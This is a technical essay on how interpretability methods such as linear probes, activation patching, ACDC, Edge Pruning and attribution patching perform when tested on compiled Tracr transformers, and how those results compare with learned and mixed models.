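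The retrained weights look ordinary. For the running-fraction task, Gupta and colleagues compared a compiled model, a retrained one and one trained ordinarily, on correct answers alone, all with the same architecture. They used KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far the weight distributions of the first two were from that of the third. It was 6.87 for the compiled model and 0.16 for the retrained one.

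This realism makes the ground truth less exact. The labels now apply only to whole heads and MLP layers, not to every weight, because training did not constrain what happens inside them. Even these labels are approximate. In the retrained running-fraction model, replacing one unpaired component's output with its output on another input changed at most 9 per cent of answers. But when Gupta and colleagues set the outputs of all the unpaired components to their averages at once, none of the answers stayed within 0.05 of the correct one, and only 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. They note that such a drastic intervention can disrupt any network. Still, a tool that reports an unpaired component in this model may have found something real.

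A more basic problem for an audit of built components is that gradient descent set all the weights in the InterpBench models. The program came from a person, but the components that carry it out are learned. Circuit-discovery scores on InterpBench therefore measure how well tools recover a known mechanism from learned weights, as Gupta and colleagues intended. A tool could score well and still miss a compiled component.

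### Compiled parts in trained models

In practice, an auditor has to find a built component among learned ones, and a mixed model reproduces that situation. An early example, *Mastering Symbolic Operations* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), attached Tracr-compiled networks for tasks such as addition, subtraction and reversing a sequence to existing language models, the smallest of which had 60 million parameters. One network computes parity. Because a compiled attention head averages, the program first multiplies every bit by the length of the sequence. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 3, 0, 3, their average is 2, the number of 1s, and an MLP layer maps 2 to "even".

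The language model and the compiled network are combined only at the output. The language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score between 0 and 1. The compiled network gives its chosen token a score of exactly 1 and all others 0, and a switch multiplies the compiled network's scores by 1 or 0. The combined model outputs the compiled network's token when the switch is on and the language model's token when it is off. In one example, the language model alone might give 148,843 for 364,425 − 216,582, and the subtraction network corrects this to 147,843.

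Weng and colleagues call the separation between the compiled network and the language model a significant limitation, and it also makes their model less useful for testing interpretability tools. The compiled network is visible in the architecture, so no tool is needed to find it. A tool applied to the language model's residual stream would miss it, but only because the compiled network is outside that stream. The Qwen model with built-in multiplication is a harder and more relevant test, because its added heads and neurons write to the same residual stream as the learned ones.

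Kim's language model, published in November 2026, combines built and learned parts in different proportions. The built part is a set of fixed tables that take up 7.96 GiB, over 97 per cent of the stored bytes. Gemini 4 Neon designed the program that fills them with statistics from 31.8 billion tokens of educational web text. The learned part is a transformer with about 103 million parameters, which was then trained by gradient descent on a further 10 billion tokens.

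The tables supply most of the model's 18 channels, each of which lists a few likely next tokens with scores. Five channels look up what usually follows the last one to five tokens. Others allow gaps between tokens, group synonyms, link associated concepts or apply explicit rules, and four use the current document instead of the stored statistics. The trained network learns how much weight to give each channel at each position. The channels' lists enter the model twice, through a memory block after the fourth layer and at the output, where the model combines them with its own predictions. A tool that reads only the residual stream would miss what the channels add at the output.

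Kim compared the model with one that had the same trained network and training data but no tables. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next word, and a model that considers 50 words equally likely has a perplexity of 50. On held-out text, word-level perplexity was 46.4 with the tables and 52.1 without them. Kim estimated that a network 1.5 times larger would achieve about the same 11 per cent improvement.

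These figures show how much the tables contribute, but not how their origin affects a tool's results, because the comparison model doesn't contain the same information in learned form. It never had access to the 31.8 billion tokens behind the tables. The model with the tables is more useful for testing a tool's sensitivity. Kim removed the rarer table entries without retraining and found that perplexity improved with every doubling of the share kept. A tester could shrink the tables in the same way and check whether the tool's estimate of their influence falls too.

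In other mixed models, the tester knows where the built component is but not exactly how it works. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights without training and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 new problems. Comparing the weights before and after the edit shows every weight that changed, which is enough to check whether a tool has located the edit but not whether it has explained it correctly.

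### Matched models

A tool may miss a compiled component because the tool is weak, because the computation is hard to detect in any form, or because something about built weights makes the component harder for the tool to detect. To separate these explanations, the tester needs to apply the tool with the same settings to a model with the function built in, a model that learned the same function, and a model with random weights. The random model shows what the tool reports when there is no mechanism to find. A lower score on the built model than on the learned one is evidence that the origin of the computation affects the tool. The scores mean little if the tool does as well on the random model as on the other two.

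Three things must be equal for the comparison to be fair:

- **Architecture.** A larger network has more components that a tool can wrongly report. Compiled models tend to be small, so the tester should either train the learned model at the compiled model's size or add idle heads and neurons to the compiled one.
- **Accuracy.** *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes networks for recognising handwritten digits, in which a language model wrote detectors for strokes and loops without seeing any images. They averaged about 49 per cent accuracy, whereas a trained network with the same architecture reached 96.7 per cent. Any difference a tool found between them could simply reflect that they compute different functions. Equal accuracy isn't quite enough either, since two models can make different mistakes, so the tester should compare their answers input by input.
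- **Input distribution.** Models that agree on ordinary inputs can differ elsewhere. Gupta and colleagues note that strict training makes unpaired components harmless only on inputs typical of the task, so a patch taken from an unusual input can produce effects that the labels don't predict.

Sometimes there is no trained model to match a compiled one. In Lehmann's experiments, architectures designed for written weights failed when trained from scratch. It is safer to start from an architecture that trains well and compile the program into it.

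The learned model may also solve the task differently, as the network that learned modular addition with Fourier methods did. A tool's scores would then reflect the difference in algorithm as well as the difference in origin. The retrained models from InterpBench can serve as the learned counterpart of a built component because training made them follow the same program, though they can't replace the built component itself. For the running fraction, Gupta and colleagues had already trained such a counterpart with the same architecture as the compiled model.

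Built and learned weights usually also differ in sparsity, so a tool may be responding to the number of zeros and not to how the weights were made. Testing two more models can separate these effects. One is the compiled model with its residual stream rotated to remove most of the zeros from its weights. The other is a sparse learned model, such as the transformers studied in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026). Gao and colleagues trained these transformers while forcing most weights to zero, and the remaining weights form compact, readable circuits.

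| Model | Origin of weights | Mostly zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled | built | yes |
| Compiled, then rotated | built | no |
| Trained to follow the same program | learned | no |
| Trained with most weights forced to zero | learned | yes |
| Random weights | neither | no |

If a tool fails on both sparse models and succeeds on both dense ones, it has trouble with sparsity. If it fails on both built models and succeeds on both learned ones, the cause is something other than sparsity, perhaps one-hot encodings or all-or-nothing attention.

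The tester should also train several learned models from different random starting points, because a gap between built and learned models is meaningful only if it is larger than the gaps among the learned ones. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, found that an SAE trained on one small language model did worse than a constant guess at reconstructing the activations of another that differed only in its random starting point. Rotating the second model's activations to line up with the first's almost entirely fixed this.

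For each model, the tester should record how many true components the tool found and how many false ones it reported. Suppose a running-fraction model has ten components, two of them true: two attention layers with four heads each, and two MLP layers. A tool that reports both true components and two idle heads has found all the true components but also reported a quarter of the eight false ones. Since most tools have an adjustable threshold, Gupta and colleagues record both rates across a range of thresholds and combine them into a single number, the area under the ROC curve. This area is 1 for a tool that ranks every true component above every false one, and 0.5 for guessing.

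### Checking that two models share a mechanism

When the learned model comes from ordinary training, its mechanism is unknown. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) offers a way to compare that mechanism with the compiled model's without interpreting it first.

Their method starts by making variants of each model, for instance by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. It then measures how well a linear map can turn one model's activations into another's, in each direction. Each round checks whether each of the two models is closer, by this measure, to its own variant than to the other model. If the two models share a mechanism, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so the average number of such results per round, w, should be about 1. The score, called congruity, is 1 − |w − 1|. It is 1 when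 w is 1, and falls to 0 when both models are always closer to their own variants.

Sun and Toneva tested the method on deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six RASP programs for this, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates, and used strict interchange intervention training to make 100 variants of each. All 600 models were at least 96 per cent accurate, so accuracy alone could hardly distinguish the programs. Congruity was high between models that followed the same program. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and duplicate-finding groups.

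All of these variants were learned, so the experiment does not show how congruity behaves when one model is built. Two models that run the same program could still get a lower score because they encode values differently. The method needs linear maps in both directions, but although a linear map can turn a one-hot position into a number, none can turn the number back into a one-hot vector. Lindner and colleagues' compressed sorting model seemed to make this change of encoding. A tester should therefore first measure congruity between a compiled model and a version retrained to follow the same program, and use that score as the reference for ordinarily trained models.

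McCann proposes fixed thresholds instead. One requires that the effects of patching each component predicted from one model correlate above 0.99 with those measured in the other. McCann trained transformers from different random starts to track nested brackets, and their correlations reached only 0.52 to 0.69, even after he aligned their weights. A built model that scored in the same range against its learned counterpart would fail the threshold, yet on this measure it would differ from that counterpart no more than learned models differ from one another.

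## Testing probes on compiled components

Of the four families of tools, probes are the easiest to score on a compiled transformer, because the source program gives the correct value of every variable at every position. Lindner and colleagues suggested such tests when they introduced Tracr. A brief search found no published study that fits probes to a compiled or written network, so the worked cases here are derived from the weights, not from experiments. The nearest published work, *Tracr-Injection* (2025), instead describes a GPT-2 model trained to carry out a RASP program, along with a linear layer that translates GPT-2's activations into the compiled model's variables. The raw activations looked meaningless, but the translated ones gave the value of each variable at each position.

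### Fitting a probe

An analyst first chooses a quantity and a place to look for it, such as the running fraction of x's in the residual stream after the second attention layer. The next step is to run the model on many inputs and record the activation vector h and the correct value y at each position. A linear probe predicts y with the formula

ŷ = w · h + b

The analyst fits the weights w and the constant b on some of the inputs and measures accuracy on the rest. If the quantity is a category, such as which letter the current token is, the probe computes one such score for each category and picks the category with the highest score.

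High probe accuracy means that a linear function of the activations predicts the quantity at the location and on the kind of inputs tested. If accuracy is low, the fitted function does not predict it, though the model may hold the information elsewhere or in another form. Neither result shows whether later layers use the information. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, find that researchers often confuse the formation of a representation with its use. They argue that a claim about linear representation is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, feature and data.

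### Probing the running-fraction model

After the second attention layer, the running fraction has its own direction, so a probe with weight 1 on that direction and 0 on all others predicts the fraction exactly.

Just before that layer, the model has not averaged anything, but a probe would still explain 52 per cent of the variation in the fraction, assuming random four-letter inputs in which x, a, b and c are equally likely. The current token determines the whole fraction at the first position, half of it at the second, a third at the third and a quarter at the fourth, and the average of these shares is 25/48, or 52 per cent. An analyst might conclude that the model had done half the averaging by then. Fitting a second probe only to the current token and its position would prevent this mistake, because it would also explain 52 per cent.

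A probe for the current letter is perfectly accurate at every layer, including the last, because no layer erases or reuses the letters' directions. But the final output depends only on the fraction, and no component reads the directions for a, b and c, so the probe detects information that the model doesn't use.

Learned networks also carry unused information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present with 82.8 per cent accuracy in a network trained on that set, and 82.9 per cent in one trained on mixed tenses. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the vectors were random at the start of training, both scores fell to about 63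 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

In a synthetic version of the experiment, smaller networks kept less irrelevant information. Tracr adds dimensions for every variable, so compiled models probably contain more unused information than learned ones of similar ability. When Lindner and colleagues used training to compress the running-fraction model, the compression discarded the unused letters.

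A model can represent the intermediate steps of a plausible algorithm without using them. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to find digit D of a number N written in base B. The standard formula divides N by B to the power D, rounds down, and takes the remainder after dividing by B. At the position of D in the prompt, probes explained 96 per cent of the variation in the quotient, which suggested that the model followed the formula. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from there with values from another prompt. If the other prompt differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the model gave the other prompt's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. The output positions were therefore using only D from that position, not the quotient.

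### Exclusive-or

Suppose a program stores two independent bits, p and q, in separate directions, and a later MLP layer computes their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. To read the XOR before that layer, a linear probe would have to score the cases 0,1 and 1,0 above some cutoff and 0,0 and 1,1 below it. No linear probe can do this, because the first two scores always have the same sum as the last two. Each sum contains the weight of p once, the weight of q once and the constant twice. The probe therefore gets at least one case wrong, so its accuracy is at most 75 per cent if all four cases are equally likely.

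In practice the probe would do worse, because analysts usually fit probes by logistic regression, and the best logistic fit to these four cases gives each a probability of one half. The probe's accuracy would then be close to chance, although p and q together determine the XOR completely.

Whether a linear probe can read the XOR of the two bits before the MLP layer computes it depends on how the compiler stores them. If the compiler stored the pair as one variable with four possible values, each with its own direction, a linear probe could read the XOR perfectly, along with every other function of the two bits. After the MLP layer has written the XOR to its own direction, a probe can read it perfectly however the bits are stored.

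Some variables in the source code never reach the residual stream. Tracr merges consecutive element-wise operations into one, so an intermediate result in the program may not exist in the network. A tester who scored a probe against the source code would then fault the probe for missing a result that the network never computes. In Chawla and Dhiman's story network, the values missing from the residual stream do exist, but a probe has to read them directly from the MLP neurons.

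### Would a learned model differ?

Learned models sometimes make an XOR readable for no apparent reason. In the 2024 post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, Marks took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. Linear probes on the language model LLaMA-2-13B could tell almost perfectly whether a prompt contained exactly one of the words "Alice" and "not". When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes' accuracy was no higher than 75 per cent.

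Readers who tried similar experiments had mixed results. One got no higher than 75 per cent accuracy with a different model, and another found that the small model Pythia-70m exceeded 75 per cent only in its last layer. A third suggested that a trained model may represent one property slightly differently when the other is present, for example because the same attention heads handle both. A linear probe can use any systematic difference of this kind to detect the XOR. Tracr rules out such differences by giving each property its own direction, so a linear probe may well find an XOR in a learned model and miss it in a compiled one that holds the same two properties.

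The way an analyst fits the probe also affects what it detects. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes a toy network in which both a single feature and an XOR were linearly readable, but the XOR needed probe weights of up to 13.3, compared with 4 for the single feature. Analysts often penalise large weights, which makes a probe less likely to pick up the XOR.

Linear probes have also failed in a well-known case involving a learned model. Lee and colleagues recount how researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello for whether each piece was black or white, and linear probes reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When Nanda and colleagues probed instead for whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, accuracy rose to 99 per cent. A piece's colour is the XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, so the first probes probably hit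 the same limit as in the two-bit example.

Lee and colleagues list many features that researchers have found as directions in language models, including sentiment, latitude and longitude, and the Golden Gate Bridge. They also list counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers used in addition along a spiral. In two models, a linear map could find a country's capital but not a company's chief executive, apparently because the training text mentioned pairs of companies and executives less often. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the claim that all features are linear is "almost certainly false" for language models, but that linear directions approximate many features well.

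*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) adds that a model can store features linearly without making them linearly readable. Overlapping directions can interfere, as with the three features that share a plane. An uncompressed Tracr model has no such interference, so every variable it stores is linearly readable. In this respect, a compiled model suits linear probes better than a learned one does. The XOR is difficult for a linear probe only because the model has not computed it yet.

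### Controls

A probe can score well by learning the task itself. To detect this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and measured how well a probe could learn the labels. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On the activations of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents this method as the baseline for judging probes.

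This control fails on a Tracr model, however. Each letter has its own direction, so a linear probe can learn any assignment of labels to letters perfectly. A probe for whether the current token is an x scores 100 per cent on both the real task and the control task, so its selectivity is zero even though the model computes exactly this variable. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a milder form of the problem in learned models, where control accuracy depended on the activations as well as on the probe. The running fraction, by contrast, depends on several tokens and has no obvious control task. Belinkov notes the same difficulty with properties of whole sentences in *Probing Classifiers* (2021).

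*Inside the Loop* (2026) instead shuffles the labels across examples as a control. This control works for the running fraction and for individual letters, because a probe with 14 weights cannot memorise thousands of shuffled labels. But a probe for the unused letters a, b and c would also pass.

Another common baseline is a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe identified parts of speech almost as well from an untrained network (96.3 per cent) as from ELMo's second layer (96.6 per cent). Darade and Thorat could also read much of their formula's intermediate steps from untrained networks. A random version of a compiled model would still carry the input letters in its residual stream, so this baseline correctly shows that a probe can read them without any computation by the model.

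Comparing a probe's results with those from a random network can be too strict a test. In a model where tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, a random head with small weights spreads its attention almost evenly over them. This computes something close to a running average, so a probe might read the running fraction from a random network. The sorting program's count of smaller numbers is a better test because it requires attention that depends on which numbers the model compares.

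A nonlinear probe solves the XOR problem, but it can succeed by computing the XOR of p and q itself, whether or not the model ever does. Two ReLU neurons in the probe's hidden layer are enough, because the XOR equals ReLU(p + q) − 2 × ReLU(p + q − 1). Hewitt and Liang recommend small hidden layers, and cutting theirs to 10 neurons raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. But a probe with 10 hidden neurons can still compute the XOR.

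### Intervening along the probe's direction

Analysts often test whether a model uses the property a probe reads by deleting the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the output changes. This can mislead. In the running-fraction model, tokens:x and is_x hold the same values after the first MLP layer, but only is_x affects the output. An analyst could read the same property perfectly with a probe on either direction, but would reach opposite conclusions about whether the model uses it.

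In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found similar duplication in learned models. When Jiang deleted a probe's direction and fitted a new probe to what remained, the new probe matched the original accuracy in every case. The better method is to keep deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. By this measure, two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 per cent of their relative accuracy, compared with less than 3 per cent for random directions.

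The random comparison would probably fail on a Tracr model. Deleting a random direction slightly changes the coordinates that encode position, and Tracr's attention heads are very sensitive to this, so random deletions would corrupt the output as well. Deleting a named variable that the program ignores, such as tokens:a, is a better comparison. Jiang's method also cannot test whether a model uses p and q to compute their XOR, because it removes only what a linear probe can detect.

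In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) intervened on compiled models but did not fit probes. Two Tracr programs checked whether the previous token was *a* and the current one *b*. For four intermediate steps, Lžičař measured how the output responded to deleting two directions that the compiler had assigned, then tested how well small changes along different pairs of directions could account for this response. The compiler's pair accounted for it almost perfectly. The best of 500 random pairs left an error of 1 to 6 per cent, depending on the step, and a typical pair left about 60 per cent. At the programs' final step, all 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's. The test also used the compiler's directions to define the response, so it could only confirm a mechanism that was already known.

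### Choosing what to probe for

Every probe requires the analyst to name a quantity in advance. Even a natural choice can be wrong, as black and white were for Othello pieces. Built components make the choice harder because they can contain quantities an analyst wouldn't expect in a language model, such as a program counter, which records the instruction to execute next.

Percepta's interpreter, for example, represents memory address j by the pair (2j, −j²). A linear probe could recover the address exactly, since j is half the first number, but an analyst who expects topics, sentiment or truthfulness would have no reason to fit one. An analyst who guesses nearly right, and probes for whether the address is even or odd, can still fail. The pairs lie on a parabola, which a straight line crosses at most twice, so no linear probe can separate the even addresses from the odd ones among four or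 more consecutive addresses.

An auditor who suspects a built component can list the quantities a programmer would need, such as counters, addresses, flags and carried digits, and probe for them. The auditor also needs inputs that trigger the component. In the multiplying Qwen, for example, a probe for a carried digit would find nothing on text that does not trigger the added modules. The list also assumes that someone designed the component. If a language model found the weights by trial and error, as in the edit that stopped a Qwen model from repeating itself, there may be no counter or flag to find.

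## Testing circuit discovery on compiled components

Circuit discovery requires less advance knowledge than probing. The analyst chooses a task, such as computing the running fraction, and the method searches for the heads, layers and connections the network uses to perform it. In a compiled model, the program determines the correct circuit, so a tester can count the connections that a method finds, misses or wrongly reports.

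### Activation patching

Most methods build on activation patching, which takes two inputs and a measure of the output. Suppose an analyst runs the running-fraction model on x, a, c, for which the correct output is 1, 1/2, 1/3. During the run, the analyst replaces the output of the MLP layer that computes is_x with that layer's output on a, a, c. The model now outputs 0, 0, 0, the correct answer for a, a, c, so this layer accounts for the entire difference in output between the two inputs. The same replacement in an idle layer doesn't change the model's output.

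An analyst can also patch a single connection between two components. The residual stream is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so the analyst can change one term of that sum for one later component and leave it unchanged for the others. An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values, and each can be patched on its own. The queries and keys determine which tokens the head reads from, and the values determine what it copies. If each input is counted separately, the small language model GPT-2 has about 32,000 connections.

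The replacement can be the activation from another input, an average over many inputs, or zero. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer activations from another input because more interpretability projects have used them. They also cite Chan and colleagues (2022), who argue that zeros and averages take a network too far from the states it can reach.

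### The ACDC algorithm

Conmy and colleagues automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the whole network and choose a threshold τ.
2. Take the connections that lead into the output and patch one of them.
3. Measure how much further this moves the network's output from the original.
4. If the increase is less than τ, keep the patch for the rest of the run. Otherwise, undo it.
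5. Do the same for the other connections into the output, then for those into each earlier component, until the search reaches the input.

The connections that remain unpatched form the circuit. If G is the full network, H the circuit so far and D the distance between their outputs, ACDC removes a connection e when

D(G, H without e) − D(G, H) < τ

D is usually the KL divergence for language models, but Conmy and colleagues used the ordinary (L2) distance between the output lists for compiled models. ACDC keeps the connections it has removed patched while it tests the remaining ones, so the order of the tests can affect the result.

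### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two Tracr models. One computes the running fraction and has a true circuit of 10 connections, and the other reverses a list and has 15. They compared ACDC with two older methods. Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches components on or off. HISP (head importance score for pruning) ranks components by gradients and, apart from ignoring the sign of an effect, is equivalent to attribution patching. The scores are areas under the ROC curve for connections, where 1 is perfect:

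| Method | Running fraction, zero patches | Reversal, zero patches | Running fraction, patches from another input | Reversal, patches from another input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.200 |
| Subnetwork probing | 0.829 | 0.801 | 0.525 | 0.193 |
| HISP | 0.679 | 0.577 | 0.679 | 0.577 |

When ACDC replaced activations with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero. It did much worse when it replaced them with activations from another input. The paper's main text ranks ACDC first on reversal in this second setting, but the paper's scores contradict that. Conmy and colleagues drew the curves pessimistically between the thresholds they had tried, which lowers the area under the curve when a method produces only a few distinct circuits, so the scores near 0.2 do not necessarily mean that a method was worse than guessing.

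The design of compiled models probably explains much of the gap. An idle component in a Tracr model outputs zero, so a zero patch doesn't change it, but it removes the contribution of a working component. A patch from another input reveals a connection only if the two inputs differ in what that connection carries. In the running-fraction model, the head chooses its tokens by position alone, and any two inputs of the same length have the same positions. Swapping the head's queries or keys between them has no effect, so ACDC would discard those connections. Conmy and colleagues therefore randomised the positions in the replacement inputs. Without this step, they recovered none of the parts that depend only on position.

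On GPT-2, unlike on the compiled models, patching with values from other inputs worked better than patching with zeros. When Conmy and colleagues switched to zeros, ACDC's score fell from 0.869 to 0.539 on completing the sentence about John and Mary, and from 0.853 to 0.701 on comparing years. Gupta and colleagues saw the same problem with zeros in a retrained model that compares the proportions of opening and closing brackets. Replacing an unused component's output with its output on another input never changed the answer, but replacing it with zero changed the answer 75 per cent of the time for the median unused component.

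The circuit discovery setting that works best on trained networks may miss much of a compiled circuit, while the setting that suits compiled circuits falsely identifies some learned components as part of a circuit. In a model with both kinds of component, it makes sense to run both settings and examine any component that appears in only one set of results.

### Edge Pruning

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train the choice of connections instead of testing them one by one. Each connection gets a number z between 0 and 1, and the component at its end receives

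z × (original activation) + (1 − z) × (replacement activation)

The network's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts all the z values together, pushing most of them towards 0 while keeping the output close to the original. At the end, the method rounds each z to 0 or 1, and the connections with a 1 form the circuit.

Bhaskar and colleagues used zero patches to test the method on the same two compiled programs. It recovered both circuits perfectly, in under five minutes each on one GPU. The reversal program took some tuning, because it was easy to make the pressure to remove connections too weak or too strong. They solved this by training for 6,000 steps, compared with 720 for the running fraction program. They could check each attempt against the known circuit, which an auditor of an unfamiliar component could not do.

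Edge Pruning also did well on GPT-2. With 200 examples of the John-and-Mary task and circuits of equal size, its circuit had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the full model and took 46 minutes to find. ACDC's circuit had a divergence of 0.92 and took more than five hours. Attribution patching took 21 seconds, but its circuit had a divergence of 3.47.

ACDC and Edge Pruning got their perfect scores on compiled models from the same two small programs, and both patched activations with zeros. These scores are weak evidence of how well either method would work on something like Loom's 22-instruction computer.

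### Attribution patching and saturated attention

Attribution patching is fast because it estimates effects from gradients instead of measuring them. If a component's activation is a on the original input and a′ on the other input, and m is the measure of the output, then

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

where the gradient ∂m/∂a comes from the original input. For a connection, the method uses the gradient with respect to the reader's input. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, point out that two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every connection in the network.

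The estimate is exact if m changes in a straight line between a and a′, and can be badly wrong otherwise. Suppose an attention head chooses between one token with a value of 1 and another with a value of 0. If the first token's score is higher by g, the head outputs

1 / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

With a gap of 20, the output is 1 to eight decimal places. A patch that changes the gap to −20 reduces the output to almost 0, so the true effect is about −1. But the slope at 20 is about 0.000000002. Multiplying it by the change in the gap, −40, gives an estimated effect of about −0.00000008, which is more than ten million times too small. The estimate is wrong because the softmax function is saturated at this gap, so small changes in the scores barely affect the output.

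The averaging head in the running-fraction model can produce the opposite error. On the input x, a, c, the head at a attends equally to x and a, since both score 100. If a patch makes x look like a later token, its score drops to 0 and the output falls from 1/2 to 0. At a tie, the output's slope with respect to x's score is 1/4, so attribution patching multiplies 1/4 by −100 and predicts a change of −25, which is 50 times too large. At the first x, the head can attend only to x and the BOS token, whose scores differ by 50, so the estimate is practically zero for any patch to the scores.

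These errors affect queries, keys and the earlier components that contribute to them. The head's output is linear in its values, so attribution patching predicts exactly how changing is_x affects the running fraction. A tester who looked only at the connection from is_x might conclude that the method works on compiled attention.

Trained networks have saturated attention too. Kramár and colleagues (*AtP*, 2024) found many important queries and keys in language models that attribution patching scored far too low. Their correction computes the new attention proportions exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the network. In the example with a gap of 20, the proportion on the first token changes by −1 and the gradient with respect to that proportion is 1, so the corrected estimate is −1, which is the correct value.

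Saturation may matter less in typical trained models than in compiled ones. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that patching a model's whole state still had 90 per cent of its usual effect when attention proportions were held fixed. In a compiled program, by contrast, the computation often consists of choosing which token to attend to.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging the slope at several points between the two activations:

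estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (1/Z) × (sum of ∂m/∂a at Z points between a and a′)

With enough points, this converges to the true effect for any smooth function. The method can vary each component's activation directly, or vary the network's input and let the activations change as a result. Varying the input takes less compute, because one set of points works for every layer.

In the example, the path runs from a gap of 20 to a gap of −20. If the points are the midpoints of equal steps, the estimates are as follows:

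| Steps | Gaps at which the slope is measured | Estimated size of the effect (true size 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15, 5, −5, −15 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 16, 8, 0, −8, −16 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 18, 14, 10, ... , −18 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 19, 17, 15, ... , −19 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the change happens between gaps of 5 and −5, a quarter of the path. With four steps, the only points in this stretch are at its edges. With five steps, one point falls where the slope is steepest, and averaging applies that slope to a fifth of the path. The placement of the points matters as much as their number. For example, the formula in *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes both ends of the path, and with five steps it gives 0.28 instead of 2.0.

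Tracr's larger gaps make this worse. If a patch changes a gap from 100 to −100, the estimated effect is about a billionth with four midpoint steps and 10 with five. The larger gap needs 100 steps to match the accuracy of 20 steps on the smaller one.

Five steps is still a common choice. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, tried between 2 and 50 steps on three language tasks. Two steps produced a poor circuit for one task, but every larger number worked about equally well, so they chose five. They also found that individual estimates remained inaccurate even when the resulting circuits reproduced the model's behaviour. Five steps may be enough to rank components in a trained language model, but these results don't show that it is enough for a component with saturated attention.

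Averaging the slope over more points does not help with a true step function, like those in Rivadeneira Quintero's gates. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, so the average is still zero.

A simple check is to repeat the analysis with different numbers of steps, such as 5, 20 and 100. If the ranking of components changes, the estimates are unreliable. If it stays the same, the analysis could still have missed a step function, so the analyst should also patch some components exactly. This is practical for whole heads and MLP layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, so patching each one takes 156 runs per pair of inputs, compared with about 32,000 for all the connections.

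### Comparisons on retrained models

The largest comparisons with known circuits use InterpBench-style models, so they measure how well the methods work on learned components.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 such models. If one score is picked at random from each method, with ties counting as half a win, ACDC beats plain attribution patching 91 per cent of the time and subnetwork probing 74 per cent of the time. It beats attribution patching with integrated gradients, which used ten steps, only 56 per cent of the time, and this difference was not statistically significant. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the retrained models and suggest that these may have hurt the performance of plain attribution patching. If so, gradient methods can fail on learned weights for much the same reason as on compiled ones.

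They also ran ACDC on the compiled originals. It identified the right components at least as well in the compiled model as in the retrained one for almost every program, and the right connections at least as well for all but five. This is the closest available result to a matched comparison, and it suggests that compiled circuits are easier for ACDC to find. But ACDC also had more chances to report a wrong component in the retrained models, which had up to four heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually had one or two.

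In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues removed the difference in size by preparing compiled, retrained and ordinarily trained models with the same number of components for five programs. At each threshold, they replaced the components that ACDC had rejected with their average outputs and recorded the remaining accuracy. These accuracies correlated at 0.80 between the retrained and ordinary models, but only 0.57 between the compiled and ordinary ones. A threshold that separates useful from useless components in a trained network may therefore be a poor choice for a compiled one.

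Mueller and colleagues' MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on four language models and on one retrained model with a known circuit for the John-and-Mary task. On the retrained model, the methods had these areas under the ROC curve for connections:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, varying activations | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 |
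| Attribution patching with integrated gradients, varying inputs | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 |

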